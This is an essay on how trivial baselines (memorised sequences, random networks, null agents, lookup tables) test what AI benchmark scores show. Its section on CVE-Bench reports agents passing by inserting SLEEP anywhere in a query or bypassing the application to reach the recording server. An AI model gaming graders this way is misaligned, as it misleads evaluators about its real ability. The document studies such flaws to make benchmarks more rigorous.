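Even a more sophisticated search may miss the best fixed sequence. Eberhard and colleagues prove that their method for improving a fixed sequence converges under certain conditions, but only to a sequence that small changes can't improve, so a very different one might score higher.

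The estimated value of feedback is too low if the search for a closed-loop policy falls short. In deterministic Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN, which would make the value of feedback negative. That is impossible, so DQN must have been far from the best closed-loop policy. The accuracy of an estimate therefore depends on both searches, and an estimate is most convincing when a fixed list of actions matches the best known agent, as in the StarCraft battles that open-loop teams won.

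### Guessing a controller at random

Researchers can find out how rare good policies are, which the value of feedback doesn't show, by drawing many policies at random and looking at the spread of their scores. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, did this for five control tasks that are often used to test learning methods.

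They used six kinds of small neural network, the largest with two layers of four units each between input and output. For each kind, they set the weights of 10,000 networks at random and ran each one for 20 episodes without training. Unlike a random policy, each network follows a consistent rule for responding to observations, and only the choice of rule is random.

| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best average of any random network |
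|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 195 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous (rock a car out of a valley) | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar (the same with three fixed actions) | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −60 | −72.8 |
| Pendulum (swing up a rod and hold it) | −140 | −635.3 |

In CartPole, over 3% of the simplest networks solved the task. If each guessed network succeeds with probability p, finding one that works takes 1/p guesses on average, or about 33 here, and 100 guesses have about a 95% chance of including at least one success. Oller and colleagues conclude that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning methods. The result shows that useful rules for responding to the pole are common, but observations may still matter, since the successful networks do respond to it.

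Successful networks were much rarer in MountainCarContinuous. Even among the largest networks without constant inputs, which did best, fewer than one in 1,000 reached the threshold. Scores this rare are also less reliable, because the best of 10,000 noisy averages is partly due to luck. Testing the best network again on new episodes would correct for that.

The Pendulum result shows only that random guessing fails on that task. The task might still be easy for a learning method if small changes to a poor network tend to improve it. Oller and colleagues note that Pendulum's scores rise smoothly enough to suit gradual learning in principle.

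### Policy information capacity

*Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) turns the spread of scores into a single number using two standard quantities from information theory.

The first is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, ten tosses have 10 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The second quantity is mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y:

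I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Policy information capacity is the mutual information between the score R of an episode and the randomly drawn policy Θ:

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − H(R | Θ).

It is high if different policies get different scores and each policy scores about the same every time. It is zero if the choice of policy has no effect on the score.

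For the ten doors, it comes to the following:

| Signs | Policies drawn at random | Scored by doors opened | Pass if all ten open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Lists of ten keys | 2.71 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Redrawn | Lists of ten keys | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Redrawn | Rules based on the sign | 1.49 bits | 0.81 bits |

When the signs are fixed, counting the doors shows how good each list is, while a pass-or-fail score reveals very little because it is almost always "fail". When the signs are redrawn, scores still vary between zero and ten, but only by luck, so the measure correctly gives zero for lists.

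The last row uses a different class of policies, those that apply the same rule to every sign. There are four such rules: use the key on the sign, use the other key, always use the left key and always use the right key. A randomly drawn rule therefore has a one in four chance of opening every door. If the rule may differ from door to door, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, and only one is perfect. The same doors can look trivial or almost impossible, depending on how the evaluator draws the policies. Furuta and colleagues call this dependence the biggest limitation of their measure.

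Another weakness is that the capacity rises as much with policies that fail reliably in different ways as with policies that succeed. Furuta and colleagues therefore also defined a variant that replaces the score with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with score r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible score. The number η controls how quickly the probability falls as the score drops, and the researchers choose the value that maximizes the capacity.

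They calculated both versions for 12 control tasks, using 56,000 random networks per task and 1,000 episodes per network. They compared the results with the average normalised score of a range of trained agents on each task. The variant had a correlation of 0.81 with these scores, while the plain variance of random policies' scores had one of only 0.37. With only 12 tasks, however, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 correlation is roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

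The study also found a correlation of only 0.14 between random networks' performance on a task and trained agents' performance, which is a reason not to judge difficulty by random policies' average scores. A high score floor makes a raw score hard to interpret, but it is a poor guide to how easily a learning method will improve on that floor.

### The effective horizon

An agent can also use random play to choose its next action. For each available action, it takes that action, plays at random until the episode ends, and records the total score. It repeats this many times, then picks the action with the highest average score. This is called acting greedily on the results of random play.

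*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tests how often this simple method is optimal across 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video games and 33 on small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers shortened some of them so that a program could list every reachable state in each environment, which let them calculate the average result of random play exactly, without sampling.

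Acting greedily on these averages was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, or about two thirds. The deep-learning method PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. So in many of these environments, an agent needs to know little more than which action works best when followed by random play.

Exact averages are not available in practice, so Laidlaw and colleagues also studied an algorithm that estimates them. It works as follows:

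1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions. After each sequence, play at random to the end of the episode, and repeat this m times.
2. Find the sequence with the highest average score and permanently adopt its first action.
3. Move on to the next time step, replaying the actions adopted so far, and repeat from step 1.

The result is a memorised sequence. If an episode has T steps with A possible actions at each, the algorithm needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps of practice. This can be written as T² × Aᴴ, where

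H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest value of H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is roughly the number of steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play is enough for the remaining steps. In the worst case, it is about as long as the whole episode.

With ten doors, fixed signs and one point per door, choosing the correct first key and then random keys opens 5.5 doors on average, compared with 4.5 after the wrong first key. With k = 1, six tries per key are enough for a better-than-even chance of getting the whole list right. This takes 120 episodes, and the effective horizon is at most 1 + log₂ 6, or about 3.6.

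If the score instead depends on opening all ten doors, the correct first key followed by random keys succeeds about once in 512 tries, and the wrong first key never succeeds. The correct key still has the higher exact average, but with six tries per key there is a 99% chance that every try fails and the algorithm has to guess. It needs about 240 tries per key for an even chance of finding the list. This puts H at about 8.9, close to the full ten steps, and searching further ahead hardly reduces it. The method then uses about 4,800 episodes, while a program that tried all 1,024 lists would need only 1,024.

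All-or-nothing scoring causes the failure, because it gives no credit for partly correct lists. Late reward alone would not cause it. If the test counts each open door but gives the points only at the end, the effective horizon stays short, because every random try runs to the end anyway. The example also shows that the two-thirds figure should be read with care, because the ten doors would count as an environment where acting greedily is optimal, even though estimating the averages takes longer than trying every list.

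Estimates of the practice PPO would need, based on the effective horizon, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount it actually needed, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier formula. In 86% of environments, they also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all. On full-length deterministic versions of seven Atari games, the simple algorithm beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three more.

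These results apply only to deterministic environments with a fixed set of actions, where some fixed sequence of actions is always optimal. The measure therefore can't show whether a task requires observations. It also ignores generalisation, the ability to apply what worked in one situation to a similar one, which many tests of learning agents are meant to measure.

### How much a controller can gain from what it observes

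The value of feedback is measured in points, so it can't show how much information an agent needs to earn them. A theorem from control theory sets a minimum for one kind of achievement, making an uncertain system more predictable. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, first stated it for a system that starts in a random state X. A controller chooses an action C, which may depend on X, and the system moves to a new state X′. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and it satisfies

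ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction a controller can achieve without observations. Each bit of information a controller gathers therefore lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one more bit.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a proof that compares the two kinds of controller directly. Once a closed-loop controller has chosen an action, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of starting states. It can then reduce the entropy by at most ΔH_open, so the final entropy is at least H(X | C) − ΔH_open on average. An observer who doesn't know which action the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the final state, so this minimum still applies. The total reduction in entropy is therefore at most ΔH_open + H(X) − H(X | C), where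 the last two terms are the mutual information.

This argument requires ΔH_open to be the largest reduction from any distribution of starting states, including distributions the test never uses. The limit can therefore be much higher than what a controller could achieve.

With ten redrawn signs, X is the pattern of signs, which has an entropy of 10 bits, and X′ is the pattern of open and closed doors. Any fixed list turns each pattern of signs into a different pattern of doors, so the entropy stays at 10 bits and ΔH_open is zero. An agent that reads every sign always opens every door, which reduces the entropy to zero, so by the theorem the agent must have gathered at least 10 bits of information.

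*Proof Explained*, an online explanation of the theorem, concludes more generally that if an agent's policy reduces entropy by more than any policy without observations could, the agent must have information about its environment. The converse doesn't hold, because an agent may gather information without using it.

*Do-Divergence* describes a related bound using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a container. The demon can sort n molecules only if its actions share at least n bits of information with its observations. This bound compares the demon's results with those it would get if its actions were unrelated to what it sees. An evaluator could make the same comparison for the ten doors by replaying an agent's key choices from one episode in another. If the agent opens all ten doors in half of its episodes and the replays do so once in 1,024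 attempts, the agent must be using at least 4 bits of information about the signs.

The theorem also helps explain why a fixed list of commands works for some physical tasks and fails for others. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to a chaotic system, in which small errors grow at every step. If errors double at each step, a controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step to keep them from growing. When small errors die out on their own, as in stable walking, there is no such minimum.

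### Bits of information are not points

The same amount of information can be worth very different numbers of points. Suppose one agent reads five of the ten signs perfectly and guesses the rest, while another reads all ten but misreads each with a probability of 10%. A sign read with 90% accuracy provides 0.53 bits, so the two agents have nearly the same amount of information:

| Agent | Information | Doors opened on average | All ten open |
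|---|---|---|---|
| Reads five signs perfectly | 5.0 bits | 7.5 | 3% |
| Reads ten signs with 90% accuracy | 5.3 bits | 9 | 35% |
| Reads ten signs and uses the wrong keys | 10 bits | 0 | 0% |

The last agent reduces entropy as much as a perfect one, because a row of closed doors is as predictable as a row of open ones. Entropy doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so converting a score into bits requires knowing the scoring rule.

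The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether a similar limit applies to optimisation in general, so that observing one more bit allows an agent to perform at most one more bit of optimisation. He measured optimisation by how precisely an agent can steer towards a randomly assigned goal, or how many bits about the goal an observer could learn from the outcome.

An agent can gain many more bits of optimisation than it observes. Suppose a device carries out a million-bit instruction only if the agent also enters a random 50-bit password. An agent that doesn't know the password gets through about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so on average it achieves about a billionth of a bit of optimisation. Once it has seen the password, it achieves about a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of optimisation. Even one bit of observation can add a lot. If the device instead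 accepts only instructions whose last digit matches a coin toss, seeing the coin roughly doubles what the agent can achieve.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which limits how predictable a controller can make the outcome. A locked device that never does anything is already perfectly predictable. Wentworth's measure concerns how many different outcomes an agent can choose to bring about, and a lock reduces that number to almost one. Passwords are an extreme case, but many tests have steps that work like locks, such as finding the right booking before changing it. In such tests, an agent's large lead over a trivial program may depend on very little information.

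### Why a score does not divide into two parts

Scores can't always be split into a part from the environment plus a part from the agent. If they could, the difference between two agents' scores would be the same in every environment, because the environment's part would cancel out. In the ten-door example, the difference changes. An agent that reads the signs and a program that plays back the correct list for the original signs both open ten doors when the signs are fixed. When the signs are redrawn, the agent opens five more doors than the program on average.

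The same happens with real programs. In Asterix, the Brute outscored DQN by 3,408 points but trailed it by 2,815 with sticky actions, which changed only the reliability of the controls. A normalised score has the same problem, because it only compares the agent with two other performances on the same test.

Even within one test, the credit for an ability can depend on what else the agent can do. Suppose an agent has to open all ten doors with redrawn signs. When it learns to read the signs on the left half of the row, its pass rate rises from 0.1% to 3.1%. When it then learns to read the other half, the pass rate rises to 100%. The second ability seems to be worth 32 times as much as the first, but the values would be reversed if the agent had learned them in the opposite order. An evaluator could average over both orders and give each ability equal credit, but this is a convention that doesn't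 follow from the scores alone. If the test counts open doors instead, each ability adds 2.5 doors in either order, so dividing the credit no longer requires an arbitrary choice.

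## What follows when a trivial program matches a system, or fails to?

A trivial program that matches a system's score takes away a reason to believe that the system is competent, but it doesn't show that the system is incompetent. The step from a score to an ability usually relies on an argument like this:

1. The system scored S on the test.
2. Only a system with competence C can score S.
3. So the system has competence C.

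A program that scores S without C refutes the second premise, that scoring S requires C. The conclusion then no longer follows, but it may still be true. With ten doors and fixed signs, a program that plays back a stored list opens every door, so opening every door doesn't require reading the signs, but an agent that opens every door may still be reading them.

Hardly any test satisfies the second premise strictly, because random actions could in principle produce almost any score. A more defensible premise is that a system without C would be unlikely to score S. The strength of the evidence is then the ratio

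P(S | has C) / P(S | lacks C).

By Bayes' rule, a score of S multiplies the odds that the system has C by this ratio. If the environment redraws the signs each episode, an agent that reads them always opens all ten doors, and an agent that ignores them does so once in 1,024 episodes. Success therefore multiplies the odds by 1,024. But if a customer-service task only requires the agent to leave the database alone, an agent that understands the rules and an agent that has crashed both pass, so the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence about whether the agent understands the rules.

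A trivial program that passes the test refutes the strict premise. How much it undermines the weaker premise depends on how likely an incompetent system is to behave like that program. Faulty agents often do nothing, so it is a serious problem if a null agent passes. A system is much less likely to contain a winning list of several thousand Atari moves unless something searched for one.

### When the trivial program fails

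A trivial program's low score rules out only the strategy that the program follows. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this with models that see only part of each question. It used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

A classifier trained on both sentences of each SNLI example was right 88.3% of the time. Trained on the second sentence alone, it was still right 70.1% of the time, about twice what guessing would achieve. The second sentences therefore contain cues that make SNLI easier than it looks. Researchers had also treated a dataset as sound if such a baseline failed on it. Feng and colleagues built two datasets that are not sound even though such a baseline fails on them.

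For the first, they made three copies of every pair, one for each label, and replaced the first sentence with the name of the label. A model that sees only the second sentence sees it with all three labels, so it can't beat chance, while a model that sees both can read the answer in the first sentence.

A baseline that sees only the first sentence would expose that trick. In the second dataset, they therefore split the label into two code words and put one in each sentence:

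| Code word in the first sentence | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. Both partial baselines therefore fail, yet a program that stores these nine combinations scores 100% without processing the rest of either sentence.

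Real data can contain cues hidden in the same way. When Feng and colleagues gave the second-sentence model one extra word, the last noun of the first sentence, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. That gain equals 15% of the questions the model had got wrong. In one of them, the extra word was "camera" and the second sentence was "The young boy is crying". The model now correctly chose contradiction, probably because the training data contains many children smiling at cameras. The word is some evidence about the scene, but no person would call the pair a contradiction because of it.

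A trivial player's failure at a game can also be misleading, as with random play in Freeway. Running several different baselines reduces the risk, but Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way to cheat. They argue that anyone who could write all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based program for the task.

An evaluator can sometimes design a test that rules out a whole class of strategies. When the signs are redrawn, for example, no fixed list of actions can beat chance. But other shortcuts may remain. If the locks that take the left key happen to have darker paint, an agent could open every door without reading a sign.

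### When the system scores below the floor

A system that scores lower than a trivial program may lack the skill, but it may also be attempting something the trivial program avoids. In Tennis, a player that never serves outscores one that plays and loses, even though the loser may be better at returning the ball.

Output format is another possible cause. *GANDR* (2026), a paper on checking legal answers, graded several systems with and without strict citation rules. Four of them scored between 17 and 37 percentage points lower under the strict rules. One lost 18.9 points mainly because it used the wrong brackets or left out a required prefix, although its legal conclusion was often right. The system that lost 36.8 points had mostly invented the labels of the rules it cited, which would be a serious fault in legal work under any format.

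Some agents never attempt the task. *Mingbird* (2026) compares its own software for running small language models with three alternatives, using 72 runs each. One alternative made no tool calls in 21 of its runs. Another lost eight runs to dropped connections and recorded them as completed. With the smallest model, the three alternatives scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the 54 stopped within two minutes, though they were allowed 90. The zeros are fair scores for the whole set-up, since a user would have got nothing from it, but they are very weak evidence about what the model could do.

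*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction from linguistics here, between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (its expression on a particular occasion). For example, a model asked about someone's mistaken belief may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

To find the cause of low scores, the *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge, which reads every attempt that scored below 0.6 and gives it one label, such as returning an empty file, solving an easier problem, or a near miss. The labels are more informative than the score alone, but the judge may itself rely on superficial cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a way to test for this by moving one cue in the record of a run while leaving the actual error in place. If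 the judge's answer changes, the cue must have caused the change.

### Finding out what a system relies on

The same kind of experiment works on the system that took the original test. A trivial program that scores well shows that a shortcut exists, but finding out whether a particular system takes it requires changing that system's input.

Suppose an agent opens all ten doors with fixed signs, and an evaluator wants to know whether it reads them:

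| Change | Doors opened by an agent that reads the signs | Doors opened by a stored list |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all the signs | 5 on average | 10 |
| Change one sign but not its lock | 9 | 10 |
| Change one sign and its lock | 10 | 9 |
| Use ten new doors with random signs | 10 | 5 on average |

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made comparable changes to the robot-arm test LIBERO. Rewording the instructions hurt the ten models' performance less than most other changes did. The models may have understood many wordings, matched a few keywords, or hardly used the instructions.

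Removing the instructions helped to decide between these explanations. Without them, a model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on a group of tasks that involve picking out particular objects. It did much worse only on long tasks. The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The model's success rate fell almost to zero, and it tended to carry out the original task.

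Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore language completely, which is too strong. Rewording the instructions still lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 15.6 points, which would not have happened if the model ignored them entirely. How much language matters depends on the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of the pi0 model still completed 96.2% of the object tasks, but only 5.4% of the tasks in the Goal group.

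The camera image evidently reveals which object task the user wants, but it doesn't reveal which Goal task, because those all take place in the same scene. A high score on the object tasks is therefore hardly any evidence that a model understands instructions, while a high score on the Goal tasks is much better evidence. Models may learn to ignore language from their training data. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training sets were unique.

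The cameras matter more, since success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues made all the images black. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for why the arm closed its gripper on empty air, that the model plays back movements without using the camera images. It isn't conclusive, because a black image is unlike anything in training and could disrupt even a model that makes little use of its cameras. A partial blackout is easier to interpret. With only the outside camera black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time, so the wrist camera must supply much of the information they use.

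A system can come to depend on an input that its task doesn't require, as the SAC walking controllers did with a sensor reading. Masking an input after training therefore tests only whether the finished system depends on it. To find out whether the task requires the input, researchers have to train a new system without it.

The most direct test for memorisation is to try the system on new instances. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't supply 13 × 12. Zhou and colleagues found that a robot model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

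Systems can also stop relying on memory. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a network that first memorised answers to modular addition problems, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. With more training, it learned a general method and then discarded the memorised answers. A score on new problems could distinguish these stages, unlike a score on the training problems.

Robot models have also improved since the first of these studies. *APT* (2026) reports 63.1% success when the arm starts in an unfamiliar position, compared with 50.3% for the best of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested.

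### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a famous imaginary example of a trivial program, a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's contributions make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

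A judge then types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its replies depend on what the judge types, so the machine is a closed-loop policy, much like the tree of histories that the Brute built for Atari games. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

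If he is right, an hour of sensible conversation does not require intelligence, and neither does the capacity to hold one whatever the judge types, because the machine has that capacity. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He claims only that some processes are too simple to count, not that all intelligent beings must think alike.

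"Competence" can mean reliable behaviour across many situations, including untested ones. In that sense, Block's machine is a competent conversationalist for up to an hour. The word can also mean a particular kind of internal process, such as reasoning or understanding, which the machine lacks. An airline that wants its customers served correctly mainly needs the first kind of competence, but finding out whether the agent understands them requires evidence about the second.

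One objection is that all machines get their intelligence from their programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. But if his table produces a clever pun, a programmer already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He compares the table to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play.

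McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table must be unintelligent. Suppose researchers had a computer model of a human mind. A program could convert it into a table by computing the model's reply to every possible conversation, so nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the model, and that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should also attribute them to the table.

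This weakens Block's appeal to the programmers, but not his whole argument. He says in a footnote that the table would be just as unintelligent if it came about by accident, because it does so little processing. The dispute is then whether work done while building a table counts as part of the process that produces its replies, which no conversation with the finished table could settle.

### Is the table too big to matter?

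Block's machine could not exist in practice. He roughly estimates that an hour's conversation might consist of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that reply but argues that it leaves the Turing test almost untouched as evidence. Suppose a judge speaks at 200 words a minute, and each word carries about 5 bits of information. That is 16.7 bits a second, so in t seconds the judge can say about 2 to the power of 16.7t different things. A table needs at least one bit for each of them. A memory of N bits is therefore too small once the conversation lasts longer than

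t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber estimates that the accessible universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough for about 40 seconds of conversation. Even a universe that could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would run out of space after about four minutes.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) also allows for the time signals take to cross such a huge memory, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a memory with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

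A judge can try only a few of the possible conversations, so the argument must also generalize from this sample to all the others. An agent that can handle fewer than half of all conversations has a chance below e^(−k/16) of responding sensibly in at least 75% of k randomly chosen ones. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A table that covers only half of all conversations does not avoid the argument, because halving the table shortens the time limit by less than a tenth of a second.

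Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's table refutes the claim that only an intelligent system could converse for an hour, but it hardly affects the claim that an unintelligent system would be unlikely to do so, because no such table will ever be tested.

Shieber's calculation applies only to pure memorisation, and Block had already suggested a hybrid that combines a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a program need only do as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences and get bored. The calculation also assumes that the judge asks unpredictable questions. Shieber notes that if the judge keeps to topics the program can handle, the conversation will look impressive to an outsider but prove nothing. In the extreme case of a published test with 100 fixed questions, the table needs only 100 entries.

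Some researchers instead make small size part of the definition of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure on which a table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb). A table for every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its score is practically zero. Block would agree with that score, but he answered a similar proposal by pointing out that a condition on how a machine produces its replies is a condition on its internal process, so anyone who adds one concedes his main point.

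### Is a memorised sequence an unfair comparison?

A memorised sequence that ties with an agent contains knowledge about the task, because a search found it, perhaps after millions of attempts. The agent's developer could therefore object that the sequence isn't really trivial. Whether this objection is enough to defend the developer's claim depends on what the claim is.

The objection fails if the claim is that the agent responds to what it sees. A fixed list of moves doesn't respond to anything, however much work went into finding it, so any score it can reach is possible without responding. The same reasoning applies to the StarCraft teams that won using only the clock, however long they trained.

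If the claim is that the agent has learned something about the task, the objection succeeds, because the search that found the memorised sequence also learned something about the task and stored it in the list of actions. The memorised sequence therefore doesn't show that a high score is possible without that competence. An arbitrary sequence with a high score would show this, provided that nobody had picked it as the best of many.

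The number of episodes the search needs also matters for the weaker premise that an incompetent system would be unlikely to score S. If a search needs a billion episodes to find a good list of actions, an agent that trained for 100 episodes probably didn't find one, and its score is better evidence that it does something other than replay a list. The Brute and DQN had equal practice, so memorisation was a realistic explanation for a high score in that comparison.

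### Would people pass these tests?

People can also look incompetent beside a trivial program. A human beginner at Asterix scored slightly less than a program that holds one action. That score isn't evidence that the beginner could see the screen, but we know from everything else people do that they can. An AI agent may likewise have abilities that a particular test fails to reveal.

Researchers can also run the comparison unfairly. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while researchers test models without preparation. It also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet. If a person is given a basket and a bottle of salad dressing and told only to "do something", they might well put the bottle in the basket, so a robot doing the same isn't much evidence of a weakness.

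This objection doesn't apply to every failure. If a bottle has been moved a short distance, people can still pick it up, and they rarely grasp at the empty spot where it usually stands. Giving people the same altered tasks would show which changes are fair. If their scores fall as far as the model's, the change has probably just made the task harder, and the model's drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

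## How should an evaluation use trivial baselines?

A null agent's score is cheap to obtain, but it helps only if evaluators compare it with the right claim and look at the tasks it passed. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. State the competence that a high score is supposed to show.
2. Choose trivial baselines that lack this competence.
3. Run them through the same grader as the agents, with the same budget and number of attempts.
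4. Inspect every task that a baseline passes.
5. Repair the task, remove it, or keep it and report it separately.
6. Compare the agents with the baselines, and with each other, task by task.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

No single baseline suits every claim:

| Claim about the system | Baselines that lack the competence |
|---|---|
| It applies a company's refund rules | Null agent, and a script that grants every request |
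| It reacts to what it sees | Memorised sequence, or an agent trained without images |
| It plans ahead in a game | Random policy, best constant policy and a short scripted program |
| Its extra steps improve on the bare model | The same model with repeated tries |

A claim about a model must also be about decisions that the surrounding software leaves to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues require this of any test of agents. If a test doesn't meet this requirement, they recommend either giving the decisions back to the model or reporting the score as the whole system's.

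The ComtradeBench paper adds that the decisions must affect the score and that agents must vary in what they choose. In one version of its trade-data test, the model's main decision was whether to retry a failed download or skip it. No model chose to skip in 120 episodes, so the experiment could not show which models decide well. The paper recommends first running fixed rules, such as always retrying and always skipping. If these score the same, the test can't measure how well an agent chooses between them.

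### Equal budgets and an honest zero

A baseline needs as many tries per question as the agents get. A program that guesses on four-option questions scores 25% with one try per question, but 76% if the test counts the best of five.

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) matched budgets in this way in *Agent in a Bottle*. They gave agents millions of small, similar questions, such as whether a product fits a shopper's search. Each agent had ten hours and five million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). That was far too little to put every question to a language model, so the agent had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a program or a small model.

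The baseline was a fixed script that used the same budget of five million tokens. It had a language model label a random sample of questions, then trained two small models on those labels. The test is about deciding how to use the budget, and the script makes no such decisions. Even so, 31 of the 60 agent runs scored lower than the better of the two small models.

That comparison slightly favours the baseline, because the researchers took the better of two models after seeing the scores. The script also got its labels from GLM 5.3 Flash, while each agent could call only its own model. An agent with a weak model may therefore have lost to the script partly because its labels were worse.

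Sonthalia and colleagues set the zero point of their scale at the score earned by answers that contain no information about the question: an empty string, a random label or a confidence of 0.5, depending on the task. The software also fills in these answers wherever an agent gives none, so an agent that submits nothing scores zero.

This choice exposes a problem with one agent's results. GPT-5.6 Sol's raw scores on the three tasks were 0.184, 0.198 and 0.500, but its average on the rescaled measure was 0.061. That is a third of 0.184, so the other two tasks must have added nothing to the average, probably because the model failed to deliver usable predictions on them. A reader who saw only the raw scores might have mistaken 0.500 for its best result.

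The empty string may be too weak a baseline for the task of extracting facts, such as a product's material, from product listings. In about 37% of cases, the listing does not state the fact and the right answer is a special "no value" reply. A program that always gave this reply would be right about 37% of the time. It would score above zero if the scoring formula counts correct abstentions, which a single run could check.

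### What the checklist and Terminal-Bench require

The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* has several items that concern trivial programs:

- An agent should not be able to pass by listing every possible answer.
- The correct answer should be too complex to guess.
- Random or trivial changes should be unlikely to produce the correct final state.
- An automatic solver should show that the tasks can be solved.
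- Developers should report statistical significance and the results of trivial agents.

The researchers used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents can break into web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent has to make the application's database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader only checked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This overstated performance by 32.5%. In another kind of attack, agents passed suspiciously often because they could bypass the application and contact the server that recorded the attack.

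Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, runs trivial checks automatically. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the test's reviewers, the reference solution must score 1.0 and doing nothing must score 0.0. Both checks run again whenever someone changes a task. Both are needed because a grader that rejects everything would pass the do-nothing check, and one that accepts everything would pass the reference check. Developers can't use the reference check on a task that comes without a solution, according to the documentation of Harbor, the software that runs the tasks.

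In independent tests by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, a null agent failed all 33 of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks they could use. They excluded another 33, mostly because the reference solution failed or gave no result on their machines, a problem they attribute to their own set-up. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the null agent still got full marks on 23 of 146 airline and banking tasks.

### Faults that a null agent cannot find

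A grader can reject an agent that does nothing and still accept bad work. To test for this, Zhang, Bai and colleagues altered each τ²-bench task's reference solution by leaving out one step or slightly changing one value. On 33 further tasks, the grader rejected the null agent but accepted at least one of these near-misses. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks.

They made similar changes to the Terminal-Bench solutions, either cutting a solution short or corrupting a file it produced. The grader accepted 44 of 133 altered results. When the researchers checked those 44 by hand, 34 still met every requirement and ten, on six tasks, were wrong. Counting every accepted alteration as a fault would have overstated the problem more than fourfold.

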